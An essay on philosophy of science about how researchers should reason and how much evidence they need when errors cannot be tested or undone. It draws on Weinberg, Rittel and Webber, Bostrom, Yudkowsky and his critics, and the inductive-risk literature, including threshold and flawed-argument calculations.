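# Epistemic standards for researchers in fields where errors cannot be tested or repeated

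## Which fields cannot test or repeat their mistakes?

Epistemic standards are rules for how researchers should reason and how much evidence they need before accepting a conclusion. These rules can be fairly forgiving in most of science and engineering, because people discover and correct mistakes. An engineer who finds a flaw in a first toaster can build another, but once a space probe has left Earth, engineers can at most send it new software, which cannot fix a leaking valve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of artificial intelligence, draws this contrast in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He adds that programmers would achieve far less if they could compile their code only once.

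Some researchers spend their whole careers in the probe engineer's position. They have to judge whether a nuclear waste store will hold for thousands of years, or whether a new technology could end human life, and no experiment can reveal their mistakes in time. In other fields, scientists can be stubborn and overconfident without doing much lasting harm, because experiments expose many of their errors. It is an open question whether researchers who lack such experiments must themselves be less biased.

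### Three properties that people run together

People call a problem "untestable" or "one-shot" for three separate reasons, and often they do not say which they mean.

A field may have no *outcome test*, meaning a test of the conclusion in the conditions that matter. Simulations, models and milder cases only approximate those conditions. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, probably because fuel and oxidizer vapours had leaked past a valve and gathered in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness. Yudkowsky points out that a centrifuge and a vacuum chamber on Earth would not have reproduced this.

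The event may also happen only once. Nobody can rerun the end of the Cretaceous without the asteroid to see whether the dinosaurs would still have died out.

Failure may also be irreversible, catastrophic or both, even in familiar work. Surgeons remove kidneys every day by well-tried methods, but a surgeon who removes the wrong one cannot undo the mistake.

Strictly, a *one-shot problem* is one in which nobody can undo a sufficiently bad failure or try again after it. Because the definition concerns failure, an event can be unique without being a one-shot problem for the people who study it.

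| Case | Outcome test beforehand? | More than one occasion? | Worst failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | Yes | Yes | Usually small, and the maker can fix the design |
| Cause of a prehistoric extinction | No | No | A wrong theory, still open to correction |
| Space probe | Only in part | One per mission, though other missions follow | Money and years of work |
| Nuclear warheads without test explosions | Possible, but ruled out by policy | Yes | A flaw across a whole design |
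| Waste repository for 10,000 years | No, the wait is too long | Few, each in its own rock | Slow contamination, hard to reverse |
| Solar geoengineering at full scale | No, short of doing it | One planet | Worldwide, only partly reversible |
| Human extinction | No | At most once | Total |

Palaeontology studies events that cannot be repeated, but its errors are harmless. Cleland (2013), in *Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun*, addresses the complaint that historical sciences are inferior because nobody can test a hypothesis about the remote past by classical experiment. Geologists can instead look for a trace that one hypothesis explains and its rivals do not, such as the thin, iridium-rich layer at the end of the Cretaceous. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in asteroids. Anyone who blamed volcanoes for the extinction before that layer was discovered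 hurt nobody, and researchers could keep returning to the rocks for more evidence.

A space probe gets only one attempt, but the loss from failure is limited. Mars Observer cost $813 million, and its failure was a serious loss to the scientists who had staked part of their careers on it, but other missions to Mars followed. Yudkowsky therefore treats the mission as one-shot for its managers but not for humanity. Whether an effort can be repeated also depends on the scale at which it is described. A shoe company can design two bad shoes and get the third right, but its founders have only one chance to launch the company. It would be a fallacy to infer that they can retry the launch because the company can retry its shoe designs.

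The obstacle to testing nuclear warheads is political rather than physical. The United States had exploded more than a thousand nuclear devices by the time it stopped testing in 1992. For decades afterwards, its laboratories had to judge ageing warheads from simulations, dismantled samples and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. A single flaw they fail to detect may be present in every warhead of the same design.

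A waste repository cannot be tested over the full period it must last. American rules for the repository in the salt beds of New Mexico cover 10,000 years, roughly twice as long as writing has existed, while engineers can heat rock samples and watch them for a decade or two. Failure would probably be slow and local, which makes it milder than some of the others in the table, but the designers will not be alive to see or repair it.

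Solar geoengineering is the proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A small release would show how the particles behave but very little about what happens to the monsoon. A release big enough and long enough to show that would already be geoengineering. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo was a milder, natural case. It cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so, but it was a single pulse, and the proposal is to spray for decades. The particles would fall out within a year or two of the last flight, so the spraying is reversible in one sense, but the rapid warming that could follow a sudden stop might do irreversible damage.

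### Questions that science cannot answer

The reactor physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the term "trans-scientific" for this kind of difficulty in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). A trans-scientific question is a question of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer.

Weinberg's best example is the effect of low-dose radiation on mutation in mice. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate. Regulators at the time accepted a dose to the public of about 150 millirems a year. For X-rays a roentgen is roughly a rem, so this is one two-hundredth of the doubling dose and should raise the mutation rate by half a per cent if the effect is proportional to the dose. Detecting that rise at 95 per cent confidence would take about eight billion mice, and even 60 per cent confidence would take 195 million. The number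 of mice needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so raising the dose about thirtyfold, to five rem, cuts the number roughly nine-hundredfold, to some ten million, but the experiment would still be impractical.

Rare accidents pose the same problem because they happen too seldom to test estimates of their probability. Engineers estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by drawing a tree of component failures and combining the known failure rate of each part. If the estimate is one in ten million per reactor per year, running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, as Weinberg imagined, would produce only one accident on average. Nor can anyone prove that the tree includes every way a reactor can fail, and an omitted one could add more to the risk than all those included.

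Some ordinary engineering projects also cannot be tested at full scale before they are built. Engineers can build a full-scale prototype of a jet engine and fix its faults, but they do not build a trial version of the Aswan Dam, and a trial dam might take a century to show its weaknesses. Engineers respond by overdesigning, as far as the budget allows.

Weinberg's category is loose. It also includes the behaviour of particular individuals and choices about which science to fund. The funding choices are matters of value, which no experiment could settle. In a letter to the journal *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, a reader complained that the examples mixed inherently unanswerable questions with those that are unanswerable only for now. The complaint is fair, and it matters in practice because waiting helps only with the second kind.

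### The planner's freeway

Weinberg's engineers could agree on what a failed dam looks like, but Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, thought that planners could not agree on what counts as failure. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued that science developed by working on "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or finding the structure of a compound, where both the task and the test of success are clear. They called nearly all questions of public policy "wicked". People disagree about what the problem is, and each definition already implies a solution, as when tracing poverty to poor schooling implies reforming the schools.

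Rittel and Webber list ten properties of wicked problems, including the three above. They argue that a solution has no immediate or ultimate test, because its consequences go on spreading for years (Proposition 4), and that every wicked problem is essentially unique (Proposition 7). They call each solution a "one-shot operation" (Proposition 5). A city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it. By the time the planners learn that it was a bad idea, the money has been spent and the road has changed the lives of the people near it. An experimental school curriculum likewise affects its pupils into adult life, and attempts to repair such effects create further wicked problems.

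A freeway can be corrected after it is built, though not "easily", as Rittel and Webber point out. San Francisco demolished its Embarcadero Freeway in 1991, after an earthquake had damaged it. Rittel and Webber count almost any public works project as a one-shot operation because it leaves traces. Such projects do leave traces, but that is a much weaker condition than having no further attempt. A failed freeway is closer to a failed space probe than to human extinction, because people are still there to try again.

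Rittel and Webber's Proposition 10 is that the planner "has no right to be wrong". They contrast planning with Karl Popper's account of science, in which researchers propose hypotheses to be refuted. In Popper's account, scientists never prove a hypothesis but only fail, after many attempts, to refute it, so their colleagues do not blame them when somebody else succeeds. Planners do not have this immunity, because other people have to live with the results of their decisions.

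The proposition makes more sense as a point about liability than as a literal demand for infallibility, which nobody can meet. When a planner's hypothesis is wrong, the harm falls on families who did not propose it, whereas a chemist whose hypothesis is refuted loses only the hypothesis.

### Where nobody is left to learn

A city can usually recover from a bad freeway, but humanity could not recover from the failures that the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorts risks by scope, from personal to global, and by intensity, from endurable to terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A ten-year Nazi-style empire over the whole world would be horrible, but it would count as endurable because humanity could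 eventually recover.

Societies have learned to handle most dangers, such as epidemics and industrial accidents, by surviving them, limiting the damage and doing better next time. Bostrom argues that this can't work for an existential risk, because the error leaves no one to learn from it. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *When Science Can't Help* (2008): sometimes the result that disproves a hypothesis is the extinction of your species. Societies therefore have to rely on foresight and be willing to pay for precautions against something that has never happened.

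Before the first atomic explosion, there was some concern that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the only way to test this by observing the outcome was to set the bomb off. Physicists now know that it could not have ignited the atmosphere. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because people can only base decisions on what they know at the time.

The argument rules out only trial and error with the terminal event itself. It does not establish how much people can learn from components, near misses and smaller disasters.

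### Bias, calibration, feedback and debiasing

Four terms from psychology recur in disputes over how researchers in these fields should think. The examples here come from Yudkowsky's (2006) survey of experiments, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*.

A *cognitive bias* is a systematic error of judgement in a predictable direction. Buehler and colleagues asked students near the end of a thesis when they would hand it in. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had expected and 7 more than they had forecast if everything went as badly as it could. If half of them had finished early and half late, their predictions would have been inaccurate but not biased.

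*Calibration* is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. For a well-calibrated person, nine in ten of the claims held with 90 per cent confidence turn out to be true. In a later study, students named dates by which they were 50 per cent and 99 per cent sure they would finish a project. Only 13 per cent finished by the first date and 45 per cent by the second.

*Feedback* is information on whether a judgement was right that arrives soon enough to learn from. Company recruiters get only part of it, because they see how the people who got the job turned out but never see the work of the applicants who were not hired. They can therefore form a high opinion of their own skill on very little evidence.

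*Debiasing* means any training, technique or change of setting that aims to reduce a cognitive bias, but it does not always succeed. Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have guarded a drawbridge against flooding. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76 per cent thought precautions unnecessary. Of those who knew that a flood had followed, 57 per cent called the city negligent. With an explicit instruction to avoid hindsight, the figure was 56 per cent.

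### The individual standard and two weaker claims

The *individual standard* is the claim that researchers on one-shot problems must each be much less biased than good scientists usually are. Yudkowsky's essays contain most of the ideas behind it. He writes in *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science* (2008) that science "only makes those injunctions that an average scientist can follow". That is tolerable when an experiment will settle the matter. But when a question has large consequences later and no practical test now, someone has to reason to the right answer before the evidence arrives. Yudkowsky also observes that anyone who reads a paper declaring some catastrophe impossible is trusting its authors not to have searched a little harder for mistakes in equations that pointed to an unwelcome conclusion.

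The standard requires less bias, which is less demanding than requiring none. But it applies to each researcher separately, so a well-run institute whose researchers have ordinary biases would fail it.

One could ask instead that the *group* be more reliable than scientific groups usually are. Rittel and Webber lean this way. They think an analyst's "world view" most strongly influences how the analyst explains a problem, and they recommend a planning process in which participants keep criticising one another's judgements. Weinberg noticed that neither side in the dispute over low-level radiation was quite willing to call the question unresolvable, and he saw merit in formal hearings, where opponents force experts to admit the limits of their science. Wei Dai raised the matter for AI research in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012), asking how rational such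 a team was likely to be and whether that would be enough for it to do more good than harm.

The other weaker claim is that nobody should act until the evidence is stronger than a scientist would normally require, though nobody has to change what they believe. This suits solar geoengineering well enough, since nobody has to start it, but it suits nuclear waste badly. The waste already exists, in pools and casks near the surface, and waiting for a better understanding of deep rock means choosing to keep it there. Where a question is inherently unanswerable, waiting will not produce the evidence.

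## Why would researchers there need to be less biased than other scientists?

The individual standard demands more than either weaker claim, so it needs an argument of its own. Yudkowsky never set one out step by step. Most of the pieces are in a series of essays that he posted in May 2008. The rest are in his survey of biases, which Yudkowsky (2008) published as a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Together they make this argument:

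1. Science can tolerate biased scientists, because experiments correct their mistakes.
2. On a one-shot problem this correction is missing or comes too late.
3. No other correction works as well as experiment.
4. People do not think better merely because more is at stake.

It would follow that the researchers themselves must supply the accuracy that experiment supplies elsewhere.

### A bad theory that broke no rules

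The essays start from one of Yudkowsky's own mistakes. At eighteen he believed, roughly, that consciousness came from time loops hidden in quantum gravity. He recalls in *When Science Can't Help* that he was careful to derive a new prediction from the theory, that the tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells would support coherent quantum states. He could have spent ten years testing this, accepted a negative result and remained a good scientist, but he could not have learned beforehand from any rule of science that his hypothesis was poor.

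In *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality* (2008), Yudkowsky treats this leniency as a strength of the system. The founders of modern science stopped deferring to Aristotle, but they also assumed that any scientist, themselves included, might cling to a pet theory. They therefore let stubborn people win by making a new prediction, running the experiment and letting others repeat it. Since nobody can win without risking defeat, the stubbornness produces knowledge. He compares this to a market, which gets useful work out of selfish people without first making them generous.

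Errors do more damage when no decisive experiment can correct them. In *Science Isn't Strict Enough* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that a scientist's mistake wastes a couple of decades at worst, whereas a single error in a hundred steps of inference "can carry you anywhere". If each of a hundred steps has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and any error spoils the result, the whole chain is sound only 37 per cent of the time. For the chain to be sound 99 per cent of the time, the error rate can be no more than about one in ten thousand steps.

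Yudkowsky recommends a stricter method, probability theory, which allows only one answer for given evidence and starting assumptions. His example is a screening programme in which 1 per cent of the women have breast cancer. The test detects 80 per cent of cancers and gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of healthy women. Of 10,000 women, 80 of the 100 with cancer test positive, and so do 990 of the 9,900 without it. A woman with a positive result therefore has a 7.5 per cent chance of having cancer (80 in 1,070). Under the rules of science, a researcher could favour a higher or lower figure until more evidence came in. Yudkowsky says a reader, Nick Tarleton, best described the danger, which is that people adopt a private standard of belief "as lax as the social one".

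However, one-shot problems often lack the known rates that screening programmes have. Yudkowsky concedes in *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science* that people do not know their own starting probabilities, let alone whether they are any good.

His youthful theory was also not a one-shot problem, since he could have lost ten years to it at worst. The essays mostly recommend strict reasoning to avoid wasting time on wrong hypotheses. That is good advice for any scientist, but it isn't a reason to think some fields need better scientists than others. The argument for that depends on cases where there is no second chance, which the essays discuss only briefly.

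### How many mistakes survive

An invented example shows how much accuracy the researchers would have to supply. The figures are purely illustrative and describe no actual field.

Suppose researchers reach 1,000 conclusions, 200 of them wrong. If experiments catch 95 per cent of the errors, ten remain, or 1 per cent of all the conclusions. In a field with the same number of initial errors but no experiments, criticism from colleagues might catch only 40 per cent, leaving 120 errors, or 12 per cent of all the conclusions.

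If criticism gets no better, the second field must start with about 17 errors instead of 200 to end up with ten. Its initial error rate must fall from 20 per cent to about 1.7 per cent, a twelvefold improvement. The share of conclusions that stay wrong is the initial error rate multiplied by the share of errors that nobody catches, so better checking reduces the improvement researchers need to make.

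| Share of errors that checking catches | Initial error rate that leaves 1% wrong | Improvement needed from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7% | Twelvefold |
| 60% | 2.5% | Eightfold |
| 80% | 5% | Fourfold |
| 90% | 10% | Twofold |
| 95% | 20% | None |

The top row has no inherent arithmetical advantage over the bottom one. Six critics who each independently catch 40 per cent of the errors would leave about nine of the original 200, slightly fewer than experiment leaves. But the critics would have to be independent, because those who share the assumption behind a mistake may all miss it.

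Bias is also only one source of error. If half of the 200 mistakes came from missing data or the difficulty of the questions, researchers with no bias would still start with 100, and 60 would remain after criticism. The physicists who underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb in 1954 had overlooked a nuclear reaction, and a less biased team might have overlooked it too.

One point in Yudkowsky's favour is that critics can be biased too, so reducing their bias should make them better at finding mistakes. Suppose that less bias halved the initial errors from 200 to 100 and raised the share that critics catch from 40 to 70 per cent. The surviving errors would then fall by three quarters, from 120 to 30. This is a good reason to want less biased researchers, though it does not show that they are the only remedy.

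### Does experiment really correct biased scientists?

Yudkowsky is describing an ideal. He accepts that science works less well when scientists play academic politics, game their statistics or don't repeat one another's experiments, but he thinks it degrades gradually. Psychology gives some idea of how far this can go. In 2015 a large group of psychologists published repetitions of 100 experiments from 2008 journals, and only about a third gave a statistically significant result again. The repetitions did cast doubt on weak findings, as Yudkowsky would expect, but only about seven years later, after somebody had organised them.

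In the comments under *No Safe Defense*, several readers disputed his picture of science. Peter Turney, who has a doctorate in the philosophy of science, replied that it was essentially Popper's and that later philosophers had criticised and revised it. An observation can refute a theory only if the observation is correct, and it may not be. When the two conflict, somebody has to judge which to give up, and bias can affect that judgement no matter how good the experiment is. Another reader, bambi, denied that scientists earn as much credit for disproving their own bad theories as for finding good ones. Colleagues forgive a negative result but rarely reward it, so scientists already have a reason to choose their hypotheses carefully.

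Both replies narrow the gap between ordinary science and one-shot research. Ordinary scientists already need some judgement of their own, and researchers on one-shot problems can correct some errors by testing components and studying milder cases. How much better their judgement must be than other scientists' depends on how many of their serious mistakes these partial tests would catch.

Correction can also come too late. Yudkowsky's main example is cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future technology will revive them. Even if the idea were sound, nobody would expect present technology to revive a frozen mammal, so the lack of a revival is weak evidence against it. Yudkowsky borrows a reader's comparison, in which people who won't consider cryonics until somebody has been revived are like people who won't board an ambulance until it has reached the hospital. This is a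 reason not to wait for proof, but it doesn't make revival likely.

The newsletter Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they carry some information. Such strict rules of evidence make science slower than some far-sighted individuals. Svante Arrhenius estimated how much warming carbon dioxide would cause in 1896, but the United Nations' climate panel did not publish its first report until 1990. Arrhenius is easy to pick out now, but a government in 1900 would have had trouble choosing between him and Lord Kelvin, who was just as distinguished and had calculated that the Earth could not be as old as it is.

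### Can anything replace experiment?

The argument depends heavily on the claim that no other correction works as well as experiment, which Yudkowsky does little to defend. He writes in *No Safe Defense* that there is "no known procedure you can follow that makes your reasoning defensible". But a procedure can be worth having even though none guarantees the right answer, and he admits that reasoning by probability theory offers no guarantee either.

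He also likens reasoning without experiment to mathematics, where one slip can ruin a proof. Mathematicians can't rely on experiments to catch their errors, yet their field is unusually reliable, largely because other mathematicians, and increasingly computers, can check a proof line by line. The comparison therefore suggests making arguments easier to check. This is harder for a claim about groundwater over 10,000 years, which rests on many judgements that nobody has written down as steps.

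The writer Topher Hallquist defended outside checking in a critique of Yudkowsky and his followers. Yudkowsky had complained that philosophy does not suit people who must settle a question, act on the answer and then find out, "possibly fatally", whether they were right. Hallquist replied that debates often drag on because the questions are hard, and that knowing about human irrationality helps little without a cure for it. He wrote that even top experts are fallible, and that the solution is for other experts to check their work.

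The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Hallquist in Slate Star Codex's *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015). He pointed out that Yudkowsky had published at least half a million words for anyone to criticise, and had argued about consciousness with the philosopher David Chalmers in the comments under one essay. Yudkowsky had also told readers of his essays on quantum physics to consult a textbook or a physicist they trusted, and said he was relying mostly on the fact that none of several thousand readers, including experts, had called the physics wrong. This shows that Yudkowsky did not avoid criticism, but it also supports Hallquist, because Yudkowsky relied on other people to find his mistakes on a subject where he could not run the experiments himself.

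Alexander added that philosophy is hard in a way that makes it seem easy to everyone who tries it. If one-shot problems are like this, a researcher's feeling of having reasoned well is poor evidence that they did, and someone else has to check the reasoning.

### What higher stakes change

Yudkowsky's chapter ends by warning that people do not become smarter just because the survival of humankind is at stake. Participants in experiments on bias make mistakes because they do not know how to do better, so a larger reward does not help. As evidence, he cites a study that offered participants in China three months' salary. He suspects that greater pressure might even make people settle on an answer too soon.

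People's concern does not grow in proportion to the stakes either. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

Higher stakes can still change how people use the abilities they have. An agency that lets one engineer approve a minor part may convene a review board before a crewed launch. The board can catch something the engineer missed even if its members are no cleverer.

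Yudkowsky also uses decision theory to argue that careful reasoning, like information, becomes more valuable as the stakes rise. The value of information is the amount by which it improves the expected result of a decision, so doubling everything at stake doubles the value. Suppose a check has one chance in a thousand of revealing a fatal flaw that engineers could then repair. The check is worth up to $1,000 for a $1 million instrument and up to $813,000 for Mars Observer. This justifies spending more on accuracy when more is at stake, but the money could just as easily go to a second team or a better simulation as to making each researcher less biased.

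### Physicists who understand bias

Yudkowsky gives one reason why researchers themselves should understand biases. He imagines a committee that has to judge whether a physics disaster is possible. The committee needs physicists, and at least one member should understand how risky it is to settle on an answer before thinking the question through. He wants the same person to understand both physics and biases, because he doubts that a scholar of biases who cannot read the equations could check physicists who know nothing about biases.

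This argument is partly persuasive. A psychologist would not notice a convenient approximation halfway through a derivation, and the physicists might not think to look for one. But one physicist with both skills would be enough, whereas the individual standard requires every member of the committee to have them. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky went further and called for a curriculum for everyone who studies existential risks. He had come across the research on overconfidence only by accident.

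Teaching people about bias can backfire. The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking the arguments they disliked, and those who knew most about politics did this more, since they had more knowledge to argue with. Someone who has learned about overconfidence can likewise find it in every opponent and never in themselves. Yudkowsky warns that this makes them slower to change their mind than if they had never heard of the bias.

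His remedy is to refute an opponent's factual errors before discussing their psychology, and to keep the analysis centred on testable claims. On a one-shot problem, this works only for the testable parts. Two experts who disagree about the rest can each attribute the other's view to bias, and no result will show in time which of them was right.

It is hard to tell who has met the individual standard, for the same reason. In *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a former member of the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's essays complained that they teach people to prefer thought experiments to real ones, which inevitably leads to errors. Yudkowsky does tell readers to accept clear experimental evidence wherever they find it, so the complaint applies better to the habits the essays may encourage than to their stated advice. A reader replying to the post suggested that people should perhaps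 sharply discount their confidence in an untested idea until they have a record of successful predictions. Researchers on one-shot problems could build such a record only on other questions, and skill at those may not carry over.

### The danger of distrusting everyone

Yudkowsky believes that people begin to grow as rationalists only after something breaks their trust in the sanity of those around them. He says his Orthodox Jewish upbringing did this for him, and that a surprising number of the rationalists he knows have volunteered similar stories, such as escaping from a cult.

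In a comment on Yudkowsky's *No Safe Defense*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that such a shock produces a "high variance response". Some people become more rational and others fall deeper into delusion, so both the most and the least rational people tend to have been through it. Yudkowsky's evidence cannot rule this out, because he heard only from people who had become rationalists. In ordinary science a wide spread of opinion can be useful, since researchers can eventually use experiments to pick out the good ideas. It is much more dangerous in a field where ideas cannot be tested this way and one confident mistake could cause the catastrophe.

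Years later, a reader called Emiya made the related point that Yudkowsky dwells on the disasters that come from following tested but imperfect rules, and gives too little weight to those that come from trying to outdo them. Emiya added that people may use the rules' limits as an excuse to do what they already wanted. Another reader, Caledonian, doubted that any warning could help, because nobody can force people to apply a method consistently, and each addition to the lesson gives them more to misunderstand.

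Turney advised people to "doubt everything, but one at a time, not all at once". He compared building a rational picture of the world to patching a hole in a sinking ship, where nobody can start from scratch. On this view, a researcher on a one-shot problem might question one accepted assumption while leaving the usual checks in place. This is safer than Yudkowsky's call to take "sole responsibility" and live without trustworthy defences.

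### Learning without failures

Even a researcher who never misused the list of known biases would be relying on one that psychologists compiled from other kinds of problem. In *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, Burton agrees with Bostrom that an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it, but argues that a list of biases does not fully answer how to think about such risks.

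Burton draws on the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who distinguished two levels of learning. People and animals learn to solve particular problems by trial and error. They also form habits in the process for solving whole classes of problems, and Bateson called this "deutero-learning", or learning to learn. These habits save them from many harmful errors later. People need habits of this kind to deal with existential risks, but they cannot form them in the usual way, because they would have no chance to learn from the first error.

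This is a serious objection because of how psychologists discover biases. They could show that students are too optimistic about deadlines by comparing when students expected to finish their theses with when they handed them in. If people had a bias that affected only judgements about extinction, no similar comparison would reveal it. Yudkowsky accepts part of this objection, writing that there was no experimental literature yet on the psychology of existential risks and that there should be.

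Burton also suspects that Bostrom's method introduces its own bias, because sorting catastrophes into types and giving each a probability encourages people to picture single events that either happen or do not, and to neglect the processes that lead to them. He offers an alternative based on the metaphysics of Alfred North Whitehead, who held that things exist only as the outcome of processes. He calls this an experiment and does not show that Whitehead's vocabulary helps anyone judge a risk more accurately.

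His example of the ozone layer is more useful. Bostrom lists the thinning of the layer as a global but endurable risk. Burton replies that people can classify it that way only in hindsight, because without the international action of the 1980s it might have become an existential catastrophe. Scientists detected the damage while governments still had time to restrict the chemicals responsible. A catastrophe that builds over decades can give researchers some feedback before it is too late, but a sudden one may give them none.

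## How much evidence is enough when an error cannot be undone?

Even a researcher with no biases has to decide when the evidence for a conclusion is good enough. If a bad mistake would leave no chance to try again, the evidence should presumably be stronger than usual, but how much stronger depends on what people stand to lose. Philosophers call this the problem of *inductive risk*, Carl Hempel's term for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and of any harm that follows.

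### Belt buckles and poisons

Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) argued that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A factory can accept a batch of belt buckles after testing a sample, but accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient requires far more confidence.

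Rudner thought the same was true throughout science. He wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's physicists had demanded for the hypothesis that their first bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had consciously asked the question in that form.

Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid judging how much evidence is enough by reporting only how probable a hypothesis is and letting other people decide whether to act on it. In his view, a scientist who reports a probability of 98 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98 per cent, and so has already judged that the evidence for that hypothesis is enough.

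Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, defended the reply anyway, using the example of a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence that it is safe might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the batch once and for all will serve either the doctor or the vet badly. If the scientist gives them both a probability that the batch is safe, each can apply their own standard. Jeffrey answered Rudner's point about levels by saying that scientists need not "accept" hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that this was a serious difficulty, and that nobody yet had a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes a probability.

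Jeffrey's division of labour works only if the scientist's probability has no value judgements hidden inside it. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that it often does, because scientists already risk harmful errors when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Her main case is a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They gave it to female rats for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Pathologists have since read the same slides twice more, and Douglas gives the three sets of results:

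| Daily dose (billionths of a gram per kg) | Rats with tumours, 1978 reading | 1980 reading | 1990 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

The 1980 reading was for the US Environmental Protection Agency. In the 1990 reading, which the paper industry requested, seven pathologists used newer categories of liver damage and settled disagreements by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules afterwards. A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as a tumour protects the public but may cost industry money for nothing, while one who counts none saves industry money but may leave the public at risk. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this problem, because they could see other liver damage at the two higher doses.

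Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, maintains that Douglas and others have never refuted Jeffrey. The pathologists could in principle have given a probability for each growth, in the spirit of Jeffrey's view, but the regulators received a count, which does not show which growths were borderline. Scientists who make such calls should at least record them so that someone with different priorities can redo the count.

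For Douglas, values enter only when scientists decide which way to lean in an uncertain case, and wanting a hypothesis to be true remains a bad reason to believe it. Brown's *For Values in Science* describes a near consensus among specialists that science cannot and should not be free of values. Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, defend value-freedom as an ideal for controlling errors across a whole community in the long run, and argue that a scientific procedure earns trust by being reliable over many uses. That defence suits most of science, but it is weakest for one-shot problems, because a bad enough error there would leave no long run in which to correct it.

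### Working out the threshold

Jeffrey's paper also sets out the standard way to turn a probability into a decision, which is to choose the action with the highest expected value. Suppose a project brings a benefit B if it is safe and a loss L if it is not, and that abandoning it costs nothing. If p is the probability that it is unsafe, the expected value of going ahead is (1 − p)B − pL. This is positive only when

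p / (1 − p) < B / L

If the loss from an unsafe project would be a thousand times the benefit of a safe one, going ahead is justified only if the odds that the project is unsafe are below one to a thousand, a probability of about 0.1 per cent. A project that is 99 per cent likely to be safe falls far short of this standard. Going ahead with it would lose about nine times the benefit on average.

Abandoning a project often does harm of its own, as it does with nuclear waste. If the harm from doing nothing were nine times B, the builders of a repository could accept a risk of about 1 per cent, instead of the 0.1 per cent that applies when doing nothing is harmless. The threshold therefore differs from the precautionary principle of erring on the side of caution, because it takes into account that not acting can be riskier.

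The formula takes B, L and p as given, so people who value the outcomes differently will get different thresholds from the same evidence, but it does show where they disagree. Two engineers might both think a project is 99.5 per cent likely to be safe and still disagree about whether to start it, because one thinks failure would be a hundred times as bad as success would be good, and the other thinks it would be a thousand times as bad.

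### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Expert reports sometimes put the risk of a catastrophe far below any plausible threshold. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The argument may not be. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

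P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would have one chance in a thousand of happening if it were. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million (a thousandth of a thousandth). The overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

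Allowing for error in this way matters mainly when the calculated probability is very small. If the report had calculated a risk of 10 per cent, the same allowance would hardly change it. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. For the same reason, doubt about an argument that catastrophe is practically certain should lower the estimate.

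Ord and colleagues estimate the rate of flawed arguments from several records, none about risk reports. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about six in every 100,000. A statistical model suggested the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Most retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest errors. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though they know a patient's life may depend on it. Ord and colleagues therefore think one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts.

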